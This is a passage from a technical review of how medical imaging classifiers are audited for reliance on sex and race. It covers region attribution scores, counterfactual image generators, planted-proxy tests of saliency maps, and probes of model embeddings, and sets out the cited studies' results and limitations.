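The large improvement for faces suggests that the region scores correctly identified areas the model used, at least for ResNet50. Hair and the lower face are in different places, so a model can stop using one and still use the other. Strong settings can also reverse a region's contribution, not just reduce it, so some of the gain may come from making signs of sex count in the opposite direction.

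On chest X-rays the method barely helped. Achara and colleagues point out that an effusion doesn't always appear in the same place, so a single map for all patients can't protect the evidence for it. The regions for sex and disease also overlap in their maps, so down-weighting the area where breast tissue lies over the fluid removes information about both. The region scores may add to the problem if some positive scores belong to areas that the biased model relied on too little.

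### What the baseline model has to get right

OSCAR rests on the assumptions that regions line up from one image to the next and that the attribution method reflects what the network uses. It also depends on the baseline model. Balancing the training data makes sex useless for predicting effusion, so the baseline model is less likely to rely on it. But the probes showed that this model still encodes sex, and Achara and colleagues don't assume that it is free of shortcuts.

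Balancing by sex doesn't balance everything correlated with sex. The researchers used only anteroposterior X-rays and kept the age mix similar across their training and test data, which removes some possible confounders. Others may remain, such as body build or disease severity. If the baseline and test models both use one of these as a proxy, step 5 subtracts it from the result along with their legitimate similarities.

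A balanced model might also need some information about sex to read the image, for instance to tell breast tissue from fluid. OSCAR would treat that as normal too, perhaps rightly in this case. A low partial correlation therefore means only that the test model's map resembles the attribute model's map no more than the baseline can explain. Both diagnostic models could still rely on sex.

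## Changing the image to see what the model responds to

An attribution map might show that the collarbones matter to a network that predicts race. The network could be responding to their brightness, their shape or their height relative to the lungs, and the map might look the same in all three cases. To test whether height matters, a researcher could raise the collarbones in an X-ray, leave everything else unchanged and run the network again. Researchers can do this kind of experiment with a *counterfactual image*, a generated version of an image in which one attribute changes and the rest should stay the same.

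Researchers use counterfactual images in two ways. Some search for visible changes that shift a model's prediction, to learn which features it responds to. Others change a sensitive attribute in the image, such as the patient's sex, and check whether the model's diagnosis changes. The second method comes close to directly measuring the model's reliance on that attribute, but only if the image generator changes the attribute and nothing else.

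### How a generator makes a counterfactual image

Most methods treat an image x as the output of a function g(a, z), where a is the attribute and z is everything else, such as the patient's anatomy, the disease and the exposure. There are three steps:

1. Infer z from the real image and the patient's recorded attribute.
2. Replace the attribute a with a different value a′.
3. Generate the new image g(a′, z).

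Many recent generators are diffusion models. During training, the computer adds random noise to images in many small steps, and a network learns to remove it. A *latent* diffusion model does this with a compressed version of the image, called a latent representation, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The network also receives the attribute, such as sex, as an input, so it can remove the noise differently for a man and a woman.

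Nobody can X-ray the same patient as a man and as a woman, so researchers check the results indirectly. *Composition*, *reversibility* and *effectiveness* are the usual checks, and *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives formulas for them. If F(x, a, a′) is the image that results from changing a to a′, they are roughly:

- Composition: the distance between x and F(x, a, a). Changing nothing should return the original.
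- Reversibility: the distance between x and F(F(x, a, a′), a′, a). Changing the sex and then changing it back should also return the original.
- Effectiveness: the error when a separate classifier predicts the attribute from the new image. It should find a′.

A generator that copied its input would pass the first two checks but fail the third. Researchers also use classifiers for the attributes that should have stayed the same, to check whether the edit changed them.

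### Searching for features that shift a prediction

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, by Oran Lang and colleagues at Google, used a generator called StylEx to study classifiers for eight tasks. The classifiers predicted sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina; cataract, poorly controlled blood sugar and low haemoglobin (a sign of anaemia) from photographs of the outside of the eye; and abnormality and whether the patient was Black from chest X-rays. Their AUROC was 0.94 for sex and 0.96 for race.

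StylEx has an encoder E, which compresses an image, and a generator G, which rebuilds it. Training minimises

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

The first term rewards images that another network can't tell from real ones, and the second penalises differences from the original. The third penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt images. Without the third term, the generator could leave out a faint feature that the classifier depended on, since the image would look almost the same.

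The generator has 5,952 internal settings, each of which controls some aspect of the image. The researchers ranked them automatically:

1. They discarded 2,048 settings from the first two layers, which tended to produce coarse and often unrealistic changes.
2. They raised and lowered each remaining setting by four standard deviations in 1,000 images.
3. They counted the images in which the classifier's predicted probability changed by more than 0.15.
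4. They kept a setting if this happened in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or about 20% in one, and if the effect had a consistent direction. They adjusted the cut-off so that about ten settings remained for each classifier.

A panel then watched animations of the changes. It included a radiologist for the chest X-rays, an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs, machine learning engineers and social scientists. The clinicians first described what changed, then the social scientists added comments, and finally the whole panel met to discuss possible explanations.

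The classifiers for the outside of the eye also predicted the patient's sex and whether the patient was over 60. The researchers could therefore see whether a feature that shifted the diagnosis also shifted the predicted sex or age.

| Change in the image | Classifier's response | Panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger left side of the heart | Abnormal X-ray more likely | Physiological: a known sign of disease |
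| Fainter vessels on the white of the eye | Low haemoglobin more likely | Physiological: a known sign of anaemia |
| Bones stand out more | Black more likely | Perhaps bone density, for unknown reasons |
| More visible vessels beneath the retina | Male more likely | Unresolved, perhaps pigmentation or short-sightedness in this dataset |
| Larger upper lungs | Black less likely | Likely confounder: lung disease and unequal screening for it |
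| Higher collarbones | Black less likely | Likely confounder: the mix of bedside and standing X-rays |
| Darker X-ray | Abnormal X-ray more likely | Data collection: sicker patients have bedside X-rays, whose exposure varies more |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin and female more likely | Behaviour: makeup is a clue to sex and age |
| Wider pale ring around the iris | Poor blood sugar control less likely, over 60 more likely | Data collection: the screening programme refers its sickest patients elsewhere |

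The eyeliner is a proxy for sex. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so makeup helps the model predict it. Another classifier gave a higher probability of poor blood sugar control when the edge of the eyelid looked paler, perhaps because diabetes affects the oil glands there. An attribution map could highlight the eyelid in both cases, but the generated images show that one feature is makeup and the other might be a sign of disease.

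The panel's explanations are less certain than the features. Before they knew the direction of the effect, the medical experts reasoned that the pale ring comes with age and therefore probably with worse diabetes. The classifier responded in the opposite way, and the explanation about referrals came only after that result was known. The panel had also expected more bedside X-rays, and therefore higher collarbones, among Black patients. But anteroposterior images, the view used at the bedside, made up 75.9% of White patients' images and 68.9% of Black patients' images. This difference matches the direction of the effect, but the view alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.535.

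Lang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses for future studies. Unlike Delavari and colleagues, they did not test their explanations on new photographs. They also chose features to show the panel partly for their visibility, so the method may have missed more diffuse proxies. The features for race came from a network trained to predict race, not to diagnose disease.

### Testing whether a diagnosis depends on race

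Ma and colleagues, who published the full version of their study in August 2026, start from the attribute. Their test checks for counterfactual invariance, which requires a model's prediction to stay the same when only the attribute changes. It has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses each X-ray into a latent representation z₀.
2. A second network changes it to z̃₀ = z₀ + λ m(z₀)/‖m(z₀)‖. Here m(z₀) is a direction, and λ sets the size of the shift. Training chooses directions that leave as little information about race as possible.
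3. A latent diffusion model generates an Asian, a Black and a White version of the X-ray from what remains.
4. The diagnostic model makes a prediction for each version, and a paired t-test checks for a difference larger than chance would explain.

The proof behind the test uses the variance of the predictions across versions of the same patient. The variance is the average of the squared predictions minus the square of their average, and it is zero only if all the versions get the same prediction. Predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, while 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.387 − 0.36 = 0.027. The equation in the paper instead compares one version with an unweighted sum over all of them. Taken literally, it would not hold even for a model that gave every version the same positive diagnosis, so the released code is worth checking before reusing the test.

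The researchers first tried the test on 1,000 simple classifiers trained on artificial data, using lists of numbers rather than images, so that they could calculate the true effect of changing the attribute. They scored each classifier by its *expected counterfactual accuracy* (ECA), the share of cases in which the average prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. They counted a classifier as biased if its ECA was below 0.8.

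The chest X-ray experiments used two collections, with 100 classifiers trained on each (ten saved versions of each of ten network architectures). The classifiers detected five findings, and race was the only attribute tested.

| Test data | Biased models detected | False alarms among the least biased |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 96.1% | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

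Removing the race information in step 2 reduced the test's false alarms. The test also produced fewer false alarms than ImageCFGen, an earlier generator from *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020). Simple comparisons of positive diagnosis rates across racial groups missed many of the biased models.

Some of the flags counted as false alarms may be correct. A classifier with an ECA of 0.85 still changes its average prediction in 15% of cases, which is a real, though weaker, dependence. The X-ray experiments had no independent ground truth, and the researchers calculated the ECA from the same generator's latent representations. If the generator altered a disease along with race, both the test and the ECA could wrongly indicate bias in the classifier. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ECA is only a proxy measure here.

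### What the rates mean for an auditor

The probability that a flagged model is biased also depends on how common biased models are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are biased, and the test has a detection rate of 96% and a false alarm rate of 15%. It flags 96 biased models and 135 unbiased ones, so only 42% of the flagged models are biased.

| Models that are biased | Flagged models that are biased | Cleared models that are biased |
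|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 86% | 4% |
| 90% | 98% | 30% |

Using the false alarm rate from the artificial data would lower the 42% in the first row to 33%. Nobody knows which row applies to the models that hospitals buy. If bias is rare, a negative result is reassuring, but a positive one is only a reason to investigate. If bias is common, a positive result is convincing, but a negative one means little because so many of the cleared models are biased.

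A second test could help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. If 10% of models are biased, a second positive result would then raise the probability of bias from 42% to 82%. But two generators trained on the same X-rays would probably make some of the same mistakes.

A t-test also doesn't measure how much a diagnosis depends on race. With enough images, it can detect a shift too small to matter to any patient. An auditor should also report how many diagnoses changed and in which direction.

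### Whether everything else stays the same

When Ma and colleagues checked their generated images, a separate classifier recognised the requested race in 89% to 94% of them. Another classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones, had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. Probes predicted race from the original latent representations with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.89, but this fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 after the change in step 2.

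These results are good, but they concern race and realism. None of them measures whether an effusion stayed the same size, and the comparison of real and generated images used only healthy patients.

Pleural effusion is also a weak clue to race in both collections, so a representation with no information about race can't keep all the information about effusions. The generator may replace some of what is missing with what it learned about each group, and so change the fluid in the image. This effect could be small, but pleural effusion was the only finding for which every classifier in both collections fell in the lower ECA range. That could be because the classifiers relied on race or because the generator changed the fluid.

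Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found a similar side effect in another generator. When they changed the patient's sex in MIMIC-CXR images, the generator also made sick patients look sicker and healthy patients look healthier. The AUROC of a separate effusion classifier rose from 0.942 on the real images to 0.978 on the generated ones.

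The cause was a training step that rewarded the generator when classifiers recognised the attributes in its images. Suppose the generator is changing the sex of a patient with a mild effusion, which the classifier gives a probability of 0.65. This step also rewards the generator for pushing that probability towards 1, so it adds signs of fluid. For attributes that should stay the same, the researchers changed the target to the classifier's prediction on the original image, here 0.65. The AUROC was then 0.945.

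Even an unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that the disease stayed the same, because an edit that raised every patient's effusion score equally wouldn't change the AUROC.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, compared their generator, RadCF, with three others. Separate classifiers judged the images after each generator had changed the patient's sex:

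| Generator | Shows the requested sex | Keeps the original effusion status | Keeps the original view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% | 89.5% |
| Diffusion | 74.3% | 85.4% | 98.6% |
| Image-space flow | 81.8% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 80.7% | 99.7% |

The two generators that changed sex most reliably also altered the effusion most. The classifiers' mistakes lower all these figures, so RadCF probably altered the effusion in fewer than 19% of the images. But the same classifiers scored all four generators, so the differences between the rows come mainly from the generators. An auditor who used the autoencoder could easily mistake a diagnostic model's response to the altered effusion for reliance on sex.

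Generators can also copy correlations that nobody labelled. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) trained a generator that edits MIMIC-CXR images from a written description. When they prompted it to remove an enlarged heart, it removed the pacemaker too, but left other devices in place. The training descriptions never mentioned pacemakers, only "support devices", so the generator must have learned from the images that pacemakers and enlarged hearts tend to appear together.

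Changing the patient's age also changed the effusion. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the edit is for. Some extra fluid could be part of what a patient might look like at 80, but the fluid has to stay the same when testing whether a model uses signs of age to diagnose an effusion. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) checks edits against a causal diagram, testing whether the variables that an attribute affects change with it and whether the variables that affect the attribute stay the same. The researcher still has to decide what the diagram should contain.

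### What it means to change a patient's sex or race

Even with a perfect generator, a change in score after changing the patient's sex doesn't show whether the model relied on a proxy or the disease became harder to see. Suppose a model gives a man's X-ray an effusion score of 0.55 and the female version 0.45. The model may have used breast tissue as a sign that the patient is a woman and lowered the score for that reason. But the breast shadow may also have covered part of the fluid, in which case a radiologist might be less certain too.

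It is also unclear what keeping the fluid the same means. Women's chests are smaller on average, so the same volume of fluid fills a larger share of the chest. A generator that changes the chest's size can preserve either the volume or that share, but not both, and the diagnostic model may respond differently to each.

The problem is more basic for race, because no anatomical feature defines it. A generator can learn only how images of patients with different recorded races differ in its training data. In the MIMIC-CXR images that Lang and colleagues used, those differences included the X-ray view. A "Black" version of a White patient's X-ray might therefore have lower collarbones, slightly different exposure and brighter bones. If the diagnosis changes, the model is responding to one or more of these differences, but the test doesn't show which. A generator trained on images from another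 city might make different changes and produce a different result.

This limits what a positive result means, but the result is still useful, because a model whose diagnoses shift with the typical differences between groups is worth examining further, whatever those differences are. Ma and colleagues describe the change of race as purely computational and recommend that radiologists inspect the images. Xing and colleagues, who edit sex and age, also acknowledge that such edits have ethical limitations.

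Causal assumptions add further uncertainty. Xia and colleagues assumed that race, sex and disease were independent, although the share of images with an effusion label differs by race in MIMIC-CXR. Xing and colleagues assumed that no unmeasured confounders affect the attributes and the image. They say this is probably false for real data and can't be tested directly with observational data.

### Checking generators against known answers

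Radiologists can help check a generator by rating how real its images look. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 generated and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Both types often got middling scores. This suggests that the generated images were not obviously fake, but an image can look real and still show the wrong amount of disease.

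In *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) made artificial brain scans of 2,002 simulated people, each with and without a small change in the shape of one brain region. They had two generative models add the change to the scans without it, then compared the results with the true versions.

If z is the true difference between the two scans and z̃ is the difference that the generator produced, their measures are

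E = (z̃ · z)/‖z‖²

A = √(‖z̃‖² − (E‖z‖)²)

E measures how much of the intended change the generator made, and is ideally 1. A measures how much else it changed, and is ideally 0. Suppose the true change is 3 units in one direction, and the generator moves 2.7 units in that direction and 1 unit at right angles to it. Then E is 0.9 and A is 1.

One generator, MACAW, often altered areas all over the brain. The other, a hierarchical autoencoder, mostly made the intended change and little else. But a classifier trained to recognise the intended change found it in 98.0% of MACAW's images and only 83.9% of the autoencoder's. This standard check of effectiveness, used alone, would have favoured the worse generator. The experiment used small, local changes to artificial scans, so it doesn't show which generator would be better at changing sex or race in an X-ray.

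Researchers can also test the whole procedure on models with a known bias. Xing and colleagues trained ten effusion models on data in which the X-ray view was an increasingly strong clue to the diagnosis. When they changed the view in test images, the share of diagnoses that changed rose from 11% for the model trained without the bias to 47% for the most biased one. The AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it did not reveal the shortcut.

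Even without the planted bias, 11% of diagnoses changed, perhaps because fluid looks different in another view or because the generator altered it. An auditor who found that 15% of diagnoses changed would therefore need a comparison model to interpret that figure.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. Their method, which needs no generator, takes an image classified as healthy, finds a similar one classified as diseased, and identifies the pixels that were enough for the diseased classification. It then shifts a small patch of the healthy image towards those pixel values until the classification changes. The result may not look like a real disease, but every change comes from evidence that the classifier has already used.

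The researchers tested the method on brain scans and photographs of skin lesions, but not for demographic attributes. Unlike a generator, it can't produce an image of the same patient with a different sex or race. But it lets an auditor restrict the edits to a chosen region, which could help test a local proxy, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray.

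## Testing explanation methods on proxies planted by researchers

On real images, attribution maps are hard to verify because nobody knows for certain which features the model used. If a pneumonia model's map highlights the patient's shoulder, the model may be wrongly relying on something there, or it may be relying on the lungs and the map is wrong. A radiologist can't tell which is true just from knowing that shoulders have nothing to do with pneumonia.

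In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) compared explanation maps of a model that estimates age from brain scans, using scans from 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and from similar healthy people. The explanation methods disagreed about the patients' enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces in the brain). According to Grad-CAM and several other methods, the ventricles strongly raised the model's age estimates, but according to others, the model gave them less weight in these patients.

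Researchers can hide the highlighted pixels and check whether the prediction changes. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the result depends on choices such as the size of the hidden patches and what replaces them.

Planted proxies give a firmer test of explanation methods. Researchers add a feature to the images, link it to the label in the training data, and confirm that the trained model relies on it, since a model can ignore a planted feature. They then check whether an explanation method finds the feature. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers are trustworthy only for handcrafted models, because several models can fit the same data equally well using different features. Most studies still train ordinary networks and measure how the planted feature affects their predictions. Many also train a *clean model*, without the planted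 link, to see what the explanation maps look like when there is no shortcut to find.

### A planted bias in artificial brain scans

Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, used a program called SimBA to make 2,002 three-dimensional brain scans by deforming one template brain. A deformation of the whole brain gives each simulated person an individual anatomy, and a local one in the left insular cortex determines whether the person has the disease. Another local deformation, the *bias effect*, marks membership of a patient group. SimBA learned realistic deformations from 50 real scans.

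The bias effect was present in 70% of the sick people and 30% of the healthy ones, so a model using only this effect would be right 70% of the time. The researchers made three versions of the dataset with the same people: one without the bias effect, one with it near the disease (in the left putamen, next to the insula), and one with it far away, in the other half of the brain. They trained the same network on each version, from the same five random starting points.

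Overall accuracy was 85% with no bias effect, 88% with the near effect and 87% with the far effect. But errors became unequal between people with and without the effect. With the near effect, the models detected 94% of the sick people who had it and 74% of those who didn't. They also misclassified as sick 27% of the healthy people who had the effect and 8% of those who didn't. When no bias effect was added, both differences were about one percentage point.

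The researchers then made maps with *SmoothGrad*, which averages the maps of N noisy copies of an image x:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gₙ)

Here E is the gradient map (the gradient of the model's score at each point), and gₙ is random noise. Averaging removes the speckle seen in single gradient maps. For each brain region, the researchers calculated a *weighted saliency score*, which measures how strongly the region was highlighted relative to the whole map.

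The maps highlighted the insula and the region with the bias effect, whether that region was near the insula or far from it. The region with the bias effect also scored higher than it did in the clean model. But the clean model's images did not contain the bias effect, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the maps responded to the model's use of the effect or only to an unusual shape in the image.

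The next experiment helps to answer this, because the images kept the bias effect and only the training changed. Stanley and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Reweighing* makes some training images count more than others, so that group and disease are no longer correlated. Each image has the weight P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label). A sick person with the bias effect counts about 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 times, and a sick person without it 0.25/0.15 = 1.67 times.
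- *Group models* start from shared training on everyone, then continue as a separate model for each group.
- *Unlearning* changes the network until a classifier can no longer predict the group from its embedding, while trying to keep the diagnosis accurate.

The table gives the gaps between the two groups in percentage points, after subtracting the gap found without the bias effect.

| Training | Gap in sensitivity (near / far) | Gap in false positive rate (near / far) | Saliency score of the bias region |
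|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 / 17 | 20 / 12 | Above the clean model's |
| Reweighing | 0 / −1 | −1 / 0 | Similar to the clean model's |
| Unlearning | 12 / 5 | 16 / 4 | Still raised |
| Group models | −2 / −3 | −1 / −2 | Similar to the clean model's |

The saliency scores tracked how well each remedy worked, which is good evidence that the maps responded to the model's reliance on the planted feature. After unlearning, the group classifier did no better than chance, yet a 12-point gap in sensitivity remained for the near effect. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the bias and disease features were too similar to separate. An auditor who saw only the classifier's result would have thought the problem solved, but the saliency map still indicated a problem. Unlearning also lowered accuracy from 85% to 79% on the clean scans, which had no planted feature to unlearn.

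With the near effect, group models still detected 93% of the sick people in one group and 72% in the other. The subtraction hides this gap because the models had much the same gap on scans without any bias effect. The gap arose because one model had trained on a group in which most people were sick and the other on a group in which most were healthy. Within each group, the bias effect was the same for everyone and could not help the diagnosis, so the maps were right not to highlight it, but a map that doesn't highlight a bias effect does not rule out a large gap between subgroups.

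### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Earlier work had given reasons to distrust some maps altogether. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that need no planted feature. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different from the trained network's. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

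Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed when the weights became random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks outlines. With integrated gradients, the signs of the pixel scores changed almost at once, but the bird in the photograph was still recognizable in a map that showed only the size of the scores.

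*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Passing is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong place.

Grad-CAM, for example, passed a test in 2018 but did badly in a much larger one by Siegel and colleagues, who used about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a British health study. They left the scans unaltered and changed what the model had to predict. A measurement such as the volume of the hippocampus correlates with others all over the brain, so a model could estimate it from the ventricles. The researchers removed the part of each measurement that could be predicted from other regions and trained networks to predict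 the remainder.

The researchers checked the result by blanking out the target region and retraining the network. The share of the variation the network could predict fell from 72% to 4% for the hippocampus and to zero for most other regions, but it was still 31% for the brain stem.

Grad-CAM's maps were diffuse and often missed the target. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, highlighted many unrelated regions. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, including when the target combined two regions or consisted of scattered lesions. On ordinary photographs, however, Grad-CAM and LRP did better than SmoothGrad. Performance on photographs is therefore a poor guide to performance on brain scans, and results from brain scans may not carry over to chest X-rays.

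Some of the highlighting that counted as an error may have been correct. Blanking out the hippocampus shows that the network depends on it, but not that the network uses nothing else. The corrected measurement describes how large the hippocampus is compared with the rest of the brain, so an accurate network has to use the rest too. A feature that helps in this way without predicting the answer by itself is called a *suppressor*. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that medical maps should prioritize regions directly related to the answer. An auditor might disagree, and would want to know if a chest X-ray model used breast tissue as a suppressor to tell a harmless shadow from fluid.

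### When nobody knows which signal to look for

Stanley and colleagues knew which region to score because they had put the bias effect there. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user doesn't know this. They used hand X-rays labelled with bone age, knee X-rays with and without arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

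To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the class paired with the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical. In each cell below, the first number is for the spurious model and the second is for the normal one.

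| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model didn't rely on it as when it did. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

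A user who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only untagged images, where the maps have no tag to highlight. On untagged hand X-rays, maps from the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The paper concludes that the maps gave no clear warning, but a similarity below 0.4 is weak on the paper's own scale, so most of the maps did differ. The measure doesn't include a comparison between two normal models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the tag.

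The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on spurious signals, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about such signals. The median fell to 2 only when the researchers both warned participants and gave them TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

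In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the maps may contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each planted signal, using simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested whether it could tell which of the remaining models were spurious. With integrated gradients, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image. On a second set of shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three signals, even when the images lacked the planted signal and came from classes unrelated to it.

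The classifier was not given the signal's location, but it was trained on 140 labelled models made for that signal. A hospital that doesn't suspect a proxy could not prepare such a training set.

### Highlighting whatever stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanation maps respond to what a model has learned or to whatever is conspicuous in the image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each class, or with no watermarks. The networks trained on the skewed images used the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 on images with the same skew to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

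The researchers tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP. Pixels under a watermark typically received about twice the average importance, regardless of how the model was trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2% to 3%.

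Brightness seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks performed as well as before, but three of the methods now tended to give the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

In a second experiment, researchers planted a diffuse proxy by darkening half of the animal photographs and lightening half of the vehicle photographs. The networks came to depend heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. Yet for four of the five explanation methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was, regardless of what the network had learned.

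### Why the results differ

In these studies, a map can highlight a local planted feature when the model relies on it. Researchers reached different conclusions about whether the highlighting proves reliance, largely depending on what they could compare it with. In the watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues found a small but statistically significant difference between the maps of networks that used the shortcut and those of networks for which it was useless. The difference was detectable across thousands of maps but not from a single one. Stanley and colleagues also interpreted their scores by comparing them with a clean model's.

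The choice of method and feature may also matter. Clark and colleagues tested neither SmoothGrad nor Grad-CAM, and a bright watermark is much easier to see than a slightly deformed brain region. But SmoothGrad also produced false alarms for the hospital tags, so using it still requires a clean model.

To train a clean model, a developer needs some idea of the proxy to know what to balance. OSCAR's baseline model, for example, is balanced for sex. An auditor with no suspected proxy, or no access to the training data, has only the explanation maps of the model under test, and the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that people rarely detect an unknown shortcut from such maps.

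The tests with blurred backgrounds and altered lightness showed that diffuse proxies are hard to detect with explanation methods, even for someone who suspects them. SmoothGrad did find scattered lesions, but each lesion has a specific location in the scan. For exposure or contrast, it is probably better to alter the feature and measure how the model's diagnosis changes. The researchers in these studies also used this approach to confirm that their models relied on the planted feature.

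### What planted proxies leave out

A planted feature is usually simpler than a real proxy. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that SimBA can represent only local deformations and simulated changes in brightness, whereas real images contain many biases that interact. Stanley and colleagues planted one effect, gave every person the correct group label and did not try to imitate any real population. Reweighing may do worse when group labels are wrong or several proxies overlap. The artificial data that Ma and colleagues first used to try their counterfactual test resemble X-rays even less.

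A planted tag or watermark also has no medical meaning, so any reliance on it is a mistake. An enlarged heart can be a clue to age or a sign of disease, and even a perfect map would not show which way the model had used it.

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions can make explanation methods look better than they are if the lesions stand out from the tissue around them. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) describes a more realistic approach, which inserts lesion-like tissue into real brain scans and leaves every pixel outside the chosen area unchanged. The planted feature is still local, so a method could find every planted lesion and still miss a signal as spread out as race seems to be in chest X-rays.

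## Does a diagnostic model use what it encodes?

Banerjee and colleagues froze a disease model and found that a probe could tell from its embedding whether a patient was Black, with an AUROC of 0.86. This shows that the embedding encodes race, but not that the model uses race to make its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless wrote that such models probably learn cues to race "and incorporate these cues in their decision making", a sentence that Glocker and colleagues quote. In the published version, Gichoya and colleagues call the ability to recognise race "an enormous risk" for every model in medical imaging.

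A probe's ability to read sex from an embedding doesn't show that the model uses sex to make a diagnosis, even if the prediction layer uses every number in the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, p and q. The effusion score is p + q, and a probe can tell men from women by p − q. Both tasks need both numbers, but adding 1 to p and subtracting 1 from q shifts the probe's result toward male without changing the effusion score. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, so only a negative result is conclusive.

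### Features from a network that had never processed an X-ray

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the inference on the same CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images as Gichoya and colleagues in the published version of their study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained probes to predict race from four frozen DenseNet-121 networks. Two were disease models, one trained on all patients and one on White patients only. The third was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the fourth was untrained, with random weights.

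| Frozen network (CheXpert) | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

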